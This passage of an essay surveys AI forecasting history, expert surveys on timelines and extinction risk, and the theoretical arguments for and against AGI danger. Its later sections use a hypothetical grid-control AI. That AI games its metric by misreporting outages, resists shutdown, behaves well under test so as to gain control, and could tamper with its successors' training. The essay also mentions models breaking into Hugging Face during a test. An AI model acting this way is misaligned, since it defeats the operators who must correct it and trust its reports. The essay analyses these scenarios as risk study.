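| Programme | Approximate spending | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: Fifth Generation, from 1982 | $400 million of public money | Computers that converse, learn and reason | Prototype parallel computers and free software, with little commercial use |
| Britain: Alvey, from 1983 | £350 million, public and private | Catch up in advanced computing, including AI | Revived university research, but did not make British firms leaders |
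| United States: Strategic Computing, from 1983 | $1 billion | A driverless military vehicle, a pilot's assistant and battle management | No vehicle fit for service; useful research in planning and computer vision |

American companies also formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. According to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, it was a response to Japan's announcement. Governments and companies could read that announcement themselves, so it is hard to credit the book with much of the money.

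Japan never gained the lead that had been feared. Andrew Pollack reported in the New York Times in 1992 that the project was ending without meeting many of its goals, and that Japan's own computer industry did not want the technology. Weizenbaum had predicted in 1983 that the Japanese would build remarkable hardware but "nothing radically in advance of American designs", which was about right. He was at least as worried about computers as Feigenbaum, but he feared different things, such as automated weapons, surveillance and a life spent talking to machines.

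### The winter that researchers saw coming

AI researchers were uneasy even at the height of the boom. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel discussion they held at the 1984 convention in Austin, Texas. Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired the panel, described a worst case for the next five years. The Pentagon's driverless vehicles wouldn't run, the Fifth Generation would go nowhere, and every start-up would fail. Big companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", but he didn't think it was likely.

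Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier. He expected large companies to fill their AI groups with people who barely knew the subject, lose millions, and complain to the top of the Defense Department. Ten years earlier a colleague had told him that he was promising too much, and he had replied that he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." (He also mentioned that he had just started a software company.)

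John McDermott, who wrote R1, disagreed with them. He thought disappointed customers would become better informed and carry on. When someone in the audience asked for successful systems other than R1, he named several, but for most of them he didn't know how much their owners used them or what they saved.

Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at Science, told the panel that the public's fears were as strong as its hopes. People from many walks of life at a seminar he had just attended worried about surveillance, unemployment and becoming cogs in a vast machine. He called the fear of losing one's job "Frankenstein Anxiety." He told researchers that the fears he listed were not groundless, but a machine escaping its makers' control was not among them.

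Much of Drew McDermott's worst case came true, although it took longer than five years. The market for Lisp machines failed first. These were expensive computers designed for Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run the same programs, and an industry worth about half a billion dollars collapsed within a year. In 1988 the Strategic Computing programme stopped new spending on AI. By the early 1990s most Lisp companies had failed, Texas Instruments and Xerox had left the field, and even XCON had become too expensive to maintain.

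The limits of machine intelligence explain only part of this. The Lisp companies would have been in trouble even if expert systems had worked perfectly, because customers could run those systems on cheaper computers. Time blames the industry's difficulties in the mid-1980s on enthusiasts who sold flashy prototypes to other enthusiasts in corporate research departments, while the corporations wanted solutions to business problems.

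### Strong AI and the futurists

The boom and its collapse had little effect on people thinking about machines with general intelligence. In his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, and he argued against that claim. He imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and his answers look like a native speaker's, although he does not understand a word of the language. He concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

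Searle, a professor at Berkeley, was not forecasting anything. His argument does not rule out dangerous machines, because it places no limit on how a machine without understanding might behave. A program could shut down a power grid without understanding the word "electricity". Futurists later used "strong AI" to mean machines at least as capable as people, a claim about ability that Searle had not disputed.

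Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) was mainly about nanotechnology, or building machines from individual molecules, but it also predicted that AI would speed up engineering enormously. Drexler hoped for material abundance and the repair of ageing bodies. He also feared that a government with such machines would no longer need its people and could dispose of them. Also in 1986, he co-founded the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit meant to prepare society for nanotechnology, and he later worked as a researcher at a related nonprofit. Of the 1980s futurists, he comes closest to having made a career of preparing society for new technology, though he offered at least as much hope as fear.

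Moravec had a salary from Carnegie Mellon, where he built robots. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated the brain's computing power by working out how much computing a robot would need to do the human retina's job, then multiplying by how many times larger the brain is. He got about ten trillion calculations per second, which he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. His argument is weakest in moving from hardware to intelligence, because a fast enough computer still needs the right program. Moravec expected intelligent machines to displace biological humanity, which many people would call extinction, but he was cheerful about it because he saw the machines as our descendants.

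Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, had the plainest commercial interest of the group, and it was in optimism. He had sold his first major company, which made machines that read print aloud to blind people, to Xerox in 1980. When he published *The Age of Intelligent Machines* in 1990 he also had a company that sold speech recognition. The book forecast steady progress in exactly this kind of technology. In later books he promised much more, including greatly extended lives and a merger of people with their machines, and lecturing became part of his business. He acknowledged dangers but expected the benefits to be far greater. (The accuracy of his many dated predictions is a separate matter.)

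The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was the most alarming of them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, after which "the human era will be ended". He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, who had hoped the machine would be docile, but Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. He doubted that anyone could prevent the singularity, because each advance would give an advantage to whoever made it first. Vinge gained something from the idea because he sold novels on this theme, but his salary as a professor at San Diego State University didn't depend on anyone believing him.

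### The mailing lists and the name AGI

In the 1990s these ideas moved to the internet. Muehlhauser attributes 18 of the 65 forecasts in his collection to a fairly tight-knit group of futurists who discussed the singularity on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and, later, SL4, or corresponded regularly with people who did. Forecasts from eighteen people who read each other's arguments every week are much less informative than eighteen independent forecasts. The collection was not independent of the group either, because the contractors who assembled it were working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was one of the eighteen.

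Yudkowsky helped to found the institute in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and lived on its donors' money. He originally aimed to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible. Within a few years he concluded that it would probably be disastrous unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem. His income then depended on people taking the danger seriously. But he already had donors for the more hopeful plan, so money does not obviously explain why he changed his mind.

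The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud, a graduate student at the University of Maryland, wrote for the Foresight Institute's 1997 conference. He used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation. He warned that such systems, together with nanotechnology, would set off an arms race and make war between great powers more likely. Hardly anyone noticed the phrase, and a student's conference paper was unlikely to make him much money.

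Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, revived the term a few years later, apparently without knowing about Gubrud. His start-up Webmind had tried to build a thinking machine but collapsed in 2001. When he needed a title for a book he was editing about machines with broad intelligence, Shane Legg, who had worked for him at Webmind, suggested *Artificial General Intelligence*. The book came out in 2007. Goertzel used the name partly to distinguish the machine he wanted investors to fund from the narrow programs that most AI researchers were building. Legg also wanted to build AGI, although he took the danger more seriously than Goertzel did, and he co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to do it.

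## How past forecasts turned out, and what experts forecast now

By 2012, people had been publishing predicted dates for human-level AI for about sixty years. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) drew on 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with human-comparable abilities. Researchers at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had collected the full set.

### Counting the dates

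Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, and if someone gave a year a 50% probability, he took that year. He counted a survey as one forecast, using the median response, so the opinions of dozens of scientists could count for no more than one futurist's guess.

The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. Human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once, so most of the forecasters were bound to be wrong, and fifteen forecasts had already failed.

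Armstrong and Sotala tested two cynical explanations for the dates forecasters give. The first is that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of those dates fell within five years of the expected death, so they rejected this explanation. The second is that forecasters always put AI fifteen to twenty-five years away, near enough to make their work seem important but too far off for anyone to embarrass them during their careers. This explanation fit the data better, since 21 of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala labelled expert fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The failed forecasts followed much the same pattern.

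Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, mistakenly, that experts forecast no differently from amateurs. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column recording how each forecaster reached a date, and read "expert authority" as "expert". Kurzweil, Moravec and Good were each counted as both expert and amateur. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the forecasts, this time by who had made them.

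| Forecasters | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but people working on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away twice as often as AI researchers in general. This fits the marketing claim, since a founder who needs investors has reason to promise results soon. Honest forecasts would show the same pattern, though, because someone who thinks AGI is two centuries off is unlikely to spend a career on it. *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, from AI Impacts, the research group Grace leads, lists this self-selection as a likely source of bias towards early dates, along with the greater chance that optimistic predictions get published. It still describes AI forecasts as potentially "fairly informative", though less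 reliable than many other kinds.

The collection was also narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts in his version came from three groups: 18 from the futurists of the 1990s mailing lists, five from the earliest AI scientists, and 23 from people whom the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser's page gives the remainder as 29, but 65 minus 46 is 19.) So "always twenty years away" may describe a few circles of acquaintances better than it describes forecasters in general.

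Even people with no stake in the answer should find AGI hard to forecast. Experts do best on tasks that repeat and give quick feedback, and forecasting AGI does neither. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind, which is a large amount of familiar work, from insight, which is a new idea. People predict fairly well how long grind will take, but are bad at predicting when an insight will come. When Moravec predicted intelligence from computing power, he treated progress in both as grind.

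The historian Henry Adams made a similar leap in 1909. He started from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling, extended the curve to technology in general and then to thought, and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025).

### Forecasts that people have marked

Kurzweil made dozens of forecasts about intermediate steps in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). The book is one of five famous cases that Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined in a later study, which found experts generally overconfident. Kurzweil graded his own forecasts for 2009 and counted 86% as correct, but volunteers recruited by Armstrong judged fewer than half of the book's forecasts for that year to be true. Volunteers who marked its forecasts for 2019 found more than half of them wrong. Much of the disagreement about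 2009 probably comes from loose wording, which markers can read generously or strictly.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is easier to check because it describes the near future in detail. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and in one of its two endings humanity is wiped out. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the early predictions in February 2026 and found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. By July they put it closer to 75%.

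At 65% of the scenario's pace, events it placed two years after publication would take about three years and one month. At 75%, they would take two years and eight months. The scenario was too fast, but a delay of about a year is little comfort to anyone who found it frightening. This arithmetic assumes a steady pace, but the most alarming part of the scenario depends on a sharp acceleration that was not yet due when the forecasters graded their own work.

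More cautious forecasters have underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asks a panel of experts for specific, quantifiable forecasts and later measures their accuracy, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The panel forecast that AI would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but the actual score was 33%. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

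On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the expected dates for general AI have moved later. In July 2026, the site's forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the first general one. It is too early to check either forecast.

### When researchers expect it

The oldest survey, from 1972, covered 67 computer scientists. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected computers to show adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. The first group's forecast had proved wrong by 1992 and, on most definitions of human-level intelligence, the second group's had by 2022. The largest group's forecast has not been proved wrong so far. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

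AI Impacts has run the best-known modern series of expert surveys. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

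The survey's respondents estimate when the chance of "high-level machine intelligence" will reach 50%. Such intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Year when the chance reaches 50% | Years from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected wait in the last column fell by 27 years over eight years. It would have stayed the same if researchers always thought AI was twenty years away. But the latest estimate is within the suspicious range of fifteen to twenty-five years, and more surveys are needed to show whether it stays there.

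The forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is asked. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants are asked instead about the full automation of labour. In the latest round, their 50% date for the automation of every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply. The two dates should be close, because a job is a bundle of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. AI Impacts says the reason for the gap, which was 69 years in 2023, is unclear. Perhaps people who are asked about occupations picture a particular nurse or judge, who seems harder to replace than a list of tasks. Quoting only 2042 as the researchers' forecast therefore leaves out a much later date from the same survey.

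When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, it used a different definition, under which AGI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other kinds of question, in 2047. Given how the panel did on the programming test, these dates may be too late, but higher benchmark scores do not necessarily mean equal progress toward AGI.

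An easier definition of AGI gives earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, describes an online poll of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. But 52% said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought it was here or at most five years away, at least 18% must hold both views. Those of them still waiting for the breakthrough are confident about when it will come, though people are bad at predicting insights. With so few respondents, each of these percentages could easily be several points off.

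Respondents were more sceptical about the route to AGI in a 2025 panel report on the future of AI research, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Critics of the industry often quote that figure, but the question was about a method, not a date. A respondent could doubt that scaling would be enough and still expect a new idea to lead to AGI by 2035.

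Experts also disagree about milestones that are much easier to define than AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. The review adds that experts on AI systems necessarily lack a track record in predicting AGI. Nobody can therefore tell how much their knowledge helps them predict it.

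### How likely they think catastrophe is

AI Impacts also asks how likely future AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The 2024 mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

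These estimates cover both extinction and futures in which humanity survives indefinitely but never regains power from machines. People also tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% even when opinion has changed less than that.

The wording of the question affects estimates of extinction risk less than it affects forecast dates. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that in 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment above 10%, depending on how the question described those outcomes. On a separate question about how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for people, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction.

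Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the 2023 survey. The survey's lead author defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, writing that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate its robustness. The low response rate seems a more serious problem than the framing. If none of the researchers who ignored the latest invitation would have given a figure of 10% or more, the true share would be about 5% of those invited instead of 51%. That extreme case is implausible, and in 2023 AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. But within each group, worried researchers may still have replied more often than calm ones.

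*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that put a slightly modified version of the question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard. Their average estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The study attributes the difference partly to self-selection among the attendees, but also to the change in wording and to more than two years of progress in AI.

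Some surveys suggest that extinction is not most researchers' main worry about AI. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and answers, "Our survey suggests not". Portfolio reports that only 3% of researchers named existential risk when a study of this size asked an open question about their main concern. These results are compatible with the AI Impacts figures, since a homeowner may see a 10% chance of a serious flood one day and still worry most about the mortgage. The AI Impacts respondents had similar priorities: 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making it easier to spread false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

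Other figures are less alarming than they sound. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if business continued as usual. But the study's examples of catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a severe cyberattack might cause without killing anyone.

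Researchers who accept some risk disagree about what to do about it. In the December 2024 survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% preferred slower development, and 29% preferred the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so comparing them does not establish whether opinion has shifted.

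### Whether people with less to sell worry less

If fear of AGI were mainly a sales technique, academics should report less of it than people at AI companies. The AI Impacts survey tests this indirectly. About half of its respondents gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the companies' own researchers cannot account for most of that half. They are probably under-represented, because frontier companies have been publishing less at the venues from which the survey draws its sample.

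The timing does not fit the commercial explanation very well either, because the worry was widespread before the companies' loudest warnings. In the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In May 2023, company executives and prominent scientists signed a much-publicised statement about the risk of extinction. If such warnings were driving researchers' fears, that share should have risen in the next survey, but it fell to 38%. The comparison is rough because the 2023 survey covered more venues, and the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment rose a year later.

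Company researchers who speak publicly give risk estimates that sound similar to survey results but are often more pessimistic. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. The median in the AI Impacts survey is 10%, but that question has no deadline and includes human disempowerment, so Hubinger is considerably more pessimistic than the median researcher.

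So are some of the people in a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, says that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about one in two. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented. People join safety teams because they are worried, so these figures say little about what a typical company employee thinks. (Mary Phuong of DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.)

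Asking both groups the same questions would give a better comparison. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities, and describes the field as divided over the risks, the timing and even the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Such interviews can show why people disagree, but 25 people are too few to measure how opinion varies by employer.

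Portfolio reports that the leaders of AI companies expect far more progress than the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert does. The leaders may know more about unreleased models, or they may be selling something, and both could easily be true. But the difference is in how much progress they promise, and it does not show that they are more afraid.

Some academics have a financial interest too, because they want grants to study AI safety or consult for the companies. Academics may also have absorbed the companies' claims about how powerful AI will become. Still, the surveys are good evidence that fear of AI extends well beyond the companies that sell it.

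### "They were wrong before"

The failure of earlier forecasts does little to show whether AGI is near, although many people dismiss current forecasts because of it. Suppose forecasters in every decade say that AGI is twenty years away. By 2026, every forecast made before 2006 would have failed, whether AGI arrives in 2040 or in 2240.

The long wait itself is some evidence, and a simple formula gives a rough idea of how much. It is a version of Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional way of estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet:

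chance of success in the next *m* years = *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + *b*)

Here *n* is the number of years of failure so far, and *b* reflects how hard the task looked at the start, when the chance of success in the first year was 1 in *b* + 1. Counting from 1956, *n* is 70. If the first-year chance was about 1%, *b* is 100, and the chance of success in the next twenty years is 20 ÷ 190, or about 11%. If the first-year chance was one in two, which is far too generous, *b* is 1 and the chance of success in the next twenty years is 22%.

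Neither figure is a serious forecast, because the formula treats 1966 and 2026 as equally promising even though researchers now have far more money and computing power. But the formula shows that even someone who ignores experts and looks only at the record of failure has no grounds for putting the chance near zero.

Past failure is a better reason to distrust a particular person or method. Simon's record is a fair objection to someone who assumes from early success on easy problems that the hard ones will soon be solved. It is a weaker objection to someone who has measured how quickly AI is improving at longer and harder tasks, though that person still has to explain why the trend should continue. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about AGI are largely about how technological change works, and that knowing about AI helps less with that question than people assume. They note that Geoffrey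 Hinton, perhaps the most eminent scientist to warn of extinction, has attributed his concern partly to being "mildly depressed".

Armstrong and Sotala sensibly concluded from the failed forecasts that people should be much less certain about any date for AI, early or late. A reader who had confidently expected AGI in 2050 should now take both 2035 and 2090 more seriously.

The forecasts they counted were also about when AI would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, so the failures are a reason to doubt that AGI is near but not to think it would be safe.

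## The theoretical case for danger and the case against it

The best-known argument that AGI would be dangerous has no dates in it. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, set out an early version in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* in 2012 and in his book *Superintelligence* two years later. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave his own version in *Human Compatible* in 2019. With a claim about timing added, the argument has five premises:

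- AGI is possible.
- It may come soon.
- Ability does not guarantee good aims.
- Most aims give a system a reason to keep running and to gain resources.
- People may fail to correct the system in time.

Suppose a country puts its electricity grid under the control of an AI system trained to keep the recorded hours of power cuts as low as possible. Saying that the system has this aim means only that it picks the actions it predicts will lower that number, whether or not it has feelings about power cuts.

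### Could a machine be general enough?

The main reason to think AGI is possible is that the human brain is a physical object and already does what AGI would have to do. This doesn't show that anyone will work out how to build AGI, but it makes a permanent barrier unlikely.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet policy, disagrees. The Internet Governance Project, which he directs, summarises a 2024 paper in which he finds three fallacies in the case for catastrophe. One is the idea of general machine intelligence, which he considers fundamentally flawed. He has a point if "general" means able to do anything, since people aren't general in that sense either. But the argument only requires the grid system to be good at engineering, programming and dealing with people, even if it is bad at other things, such as poetry.

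### Could it come soon?

Geoffrey Hinton thinks AI will eventually match Einstein, "maybe not in the next few years" but perhaps within twenty, according to Fortune (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. They learn mostly from text, which contains little of what a child learns about the physical world by watching and touching it. They also produce their answers one piece at a time, so LeCun expects mistakes to build up. If each step has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of getting through 100 steps is 37%, and the chance of getting through 1,000 is 0.004%.

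That calculation assumes that the system never notices and repairs a mistake, but a program can run its own code, read the error message and try again. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from only seconds in 2023. LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to answer. But he has proposed his own design for a machine with human-level intelligence, so he accepts that such a machine is possible and disputes how and when it could be built.

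*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a different reason to expect delay. Putting a method to use takes longer than inventing it. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Similarly, no sensible utility would hand control of its grid to a new program in the first year, and regulators would probably forbid it.

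This is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform the whole economy overnight. It is less reassuring about the companies that build AI, because they can use a new system before anyone else adopts it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, which didn't depend on any customer using them.

### Would a capable system have good aims?

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final aim. Someone can know what people want without acting on it, as swindlers do. Similarly, the grid system might have an accurate model of its operators' wish for electricity in every home. But its makers trained it to lower the recorded hours of power cuts, and it could do that by leaving remote villages unconnected or by logging a cut as planned maintenance. Wiener's bottle factory example from 1960 has the same problem,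 although the machine in it was too simple to model what people wanted.

The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to produce. Engineers train a system on human writing, correct it for months and discard versions that misbehave, so they don't choose its aims at random. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a system would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with an important one, and that a system which took its instructions absurdly literally would fail early. A cautious utility, for example, would try the grid system in one district first, and somebody there would notice what it was doing to the villages.

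Bostrom answers with what he calls the treacherous turn. A system that understands it is being tested may behave well in order to be given control of the grid. Passing the test is no evidence that a system is trustworthy if untrustworthy systems would pass too.

This is a serious problem for testing, but it also makes the fear hard to refute, since a believer can explain away any amount of good behaviour. The fear deserves much weight only if some evidence could count against it. Researchers can look for such evidence by examining a model's internal workings, or by checking whether it behaves differently when it appears to recognise a test.

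### Why would it resist being switched off?

Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers were careful, because it can't win games while it is off. Russell makes the same point about a robot sent for coffee, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Bostrom calls the general idea "instrumental convergence", meaning that systems with very different final aims would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

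Suppose the grid's operators decide to switch the system off for a week to stop it logging power cuts as maintenance. The system predicts more recorded cuts while it is off, and more still once the records are accurate. Preventing the shutdown would therefore keep the number of recorded cuts lower, as would having more generators, money and computing power.

The second fallacy Mueller describes is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human-like goals, desires and self-preservation to machines. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, similarly argues that people's drive to dominate comes from their evolution as social animals, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce it. The article is probably right about ambition and the fear of death, but the grid system avoids being switched off without having either, because being switched off would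 prevent it from completing its task.

A stronger objection, from LeCun, is that people choose a machine's objectives and can build safeguards into them. He thinks designers would have to be remarkably foolish to give a very powerful machine an open-ended aim without safeguards. Limited aims would also help, because a system told to cut outages by a tenth this winter has little left to gain once it has done so. Even a system with an open-ended aim may have too little reason to seize another generator if doing so is difficult or risky. Most aims plausibly give a system some reason to gain resources, but it doesn't follow that most systems would fight their operators for them.

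Russell doubts that anyone can list all the necessary safeguards in advance. He would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game*, first published in 2016, he and three colleagues showed why this uncertainty could lead a machine to let people switch it off.

Suppose the grid system is trying to serve the public and is considering a plan that it gives an 80% chance of benefiting the public by 10 points and a 20% chance of harming it by 20. The average value of going ahead is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 points. If the system lets an operator decide, and the operator stops the plan whenever it is bad, the average value is 0.8 × 10, or 8 points, so the system does better by leaving the switch alone. If the system were certain that the plan was good, going ahead would be worth the full 10 points, and letting the operator decide could only lower that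 value.

So the danger comes partly from misplaced certainty, which designers can try to avoid. But the calculation assumes that the operator can recognise a bad plan. It also assumes that the system really is trying to serve the public, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that through training.

### Could people stop it?

The third fallacy Mueller identifies is the assumption that superior calculating intelligence would give a machine unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions. The grid system can't build a power station through intelligence alone. It needs construction crews, permits and money, which people can refuse to provide.

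But a system can do great harm with much less than unlimited control. This one already controls the electricity supply, and its operators may hesitate to switch it off if hospitals would lose power. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from the power people give it, and would limit that power through audits, restricted permissions and human control. For the grid, that might mean keeping engineers on the night shift who can run it by hand. This would probably work, but the engineers cost money, and a utility under pressure to cut its prices might dismiss them.

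Chan and colleagues expect a similar problem in AI research. As people do less of the work, they lose chances to notice faults and the expertise to fix them. A system with bad aims could also tamper with the training of its successors.

A country that lost its electrical grid could suffer terribly, but humanity would survive. To threaten everyone, one or more AI systems would have to gain power over much more than a grid, keep it against determined opposition and use it in ways that people could not survive. Mueller's objection is strongest here, because nobody knows how much additional intelligence helps against physical and political obstacles. Chan and colleagues concede that even systems far better than people at most things might not speed up technological progress much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

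Bostrom can answer that a sufficiently superior machine would find ways round these obstacles, perhaps ones that people cannot foresee. That is possible, but the argument relies on abilities that nobody can describe. It also depends on machines becoming vastly superior before people learn to control earlier ones. Slower progress would give people more chances to learn, though not necessarily enough. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who long expected gradual progress and a good outcome, now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

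### If AI improves AI

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process could run through people, AI agents and data centres together, rather than through a single program rewriting itself, as long as the improvements from one round help produce the next. It adds that a growing role for AI in research doesn't by itself show that such a process is under way.

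A simple series shows why the strength of the feedback matters. Let the first round of improvement be worth one unit, and let each later round yield *r* times as much as the one before:

total gain = 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …

When *r* is below 1, this levels off at 1 ÷ (1 − *r*). When *r* is 1 or more, it grows without limit.

| *r* | Gain in the tenth round | Total after ten rounds | Eventual total |
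|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 5.2 | 26 | No limit |

At *r* = 0.5, the machines keep improving each other forever but never get past two units. Good's argument shows that a second round is possible, but not what *r* is.

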